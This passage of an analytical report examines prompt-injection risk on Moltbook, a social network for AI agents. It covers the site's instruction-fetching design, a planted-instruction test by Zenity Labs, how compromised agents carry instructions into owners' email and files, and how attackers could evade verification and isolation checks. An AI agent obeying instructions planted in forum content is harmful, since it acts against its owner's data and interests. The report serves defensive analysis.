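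The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Moltbook told its member agents to fetch and follow instructions from its website every few hours, so whoever controlled the site could have given them all harmful instructions at once. Isolating individual agents would not have stopped such an attack, because the harm would have come from the site they all trusted.

The assumption of 10 contacts per agent also fails for ordinary posts. If 5,000 agents read a post and 0.1% act on it, the post creates five new cases. The spread would die out only if fewer than 0.02% acted on it. Zenity Labs got some agents on Moltbook to follow a harmless planted instruction, and found that several posts stayed at the top of the main feed for weeks. For a forum, hiding a suspect post from the feed is probably more urgent than deciding what to do with its author.

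The agents on the Moltbook forum also worked elsewhere as personal assistants or coding agents. An agent that picked up a bad instruction on the forum could then act on it in its owner's email or files. Closing its Moltbook account would stop it from posting there but would not remove the instruction from the agent.

### The checks that Moltbook uses now

SkillsCat's *Moltbook*, a copy of the instructions that the site gives to agents, describes a much stricter system. It doesn't give dates for most of the checks, though it mentions that some owners claimed their agents before email verification existed.

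An owner now confirms an email address and posts from an account on the social network X, and each X account can be used to verify only one agent. Before a post appears, the agent may have to solve an arithmetic problem written in garbled text within five minutes. The site suspends an agent after ten failures in a row, but agents it trusts skip the puzzle. During its first 24 hours, an agent can't send private messages and can post only once every two hours instead of every half hour.

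The X account requirement does the most to limit how many identities one person can have. Someone with 88 agents would need 88 accounts, which is inconvenient but not very expensive. The puzzle keeps out simple scripts and people who type by hand, but a person can have a language model solve it, and solving it is not evidence of good intentions. An attacker can wait out the first-day limits. None of these checks would stop someone who had hijacked an established agent, which the open database had made possible.

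Meta announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which the Meta executive Vishal Shah called Moltbook "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". By the site's own count in June, people had verified only about 207,000 of its 2.9 million registered agents, or 7%.

### From 80 agents to an open network

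The largest group in these experiments had 80 agents, whereas *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts on Moltbook. This difference in size may matter less than how much the defender can see. Wang and colleagues' detector received every message and a complete map of the links between agents. The marketplace has neither, because two agents that meet on its site can continue their conversation elsewhere.

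The laboratory groups also worked on tasks with known answers, which made it easy to tell when an agent had gone wrong. Their attackers did not change tactics to get past the defence. When all the agents in an experiment used the same model, the same trick was likely to work on many of them. An open network may have more variety, which would slow the spread, but most of Moltbook's agents ran on the same free software, OpenClaw.

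Groups like these are not yet common in companies either. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in Australia in mid-2026, found that few deliberately connected their agents, except in coding tools that hand parts of a job to helper agents. Agents in other firms mostly interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. If a company connects its agents, its setup will resemble the experiments fairly closely, because the company can read all the messages and knows every agent in the group.

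In an open network, an isolated operator can come back, which no attacker in these experiments did. Suppose a service improves until it isolates each compromised agent after three contacts, so that each agent creates only 0.9 new cases. An operator who returns four times under new names would still create 4.5 new cases across the five identities.
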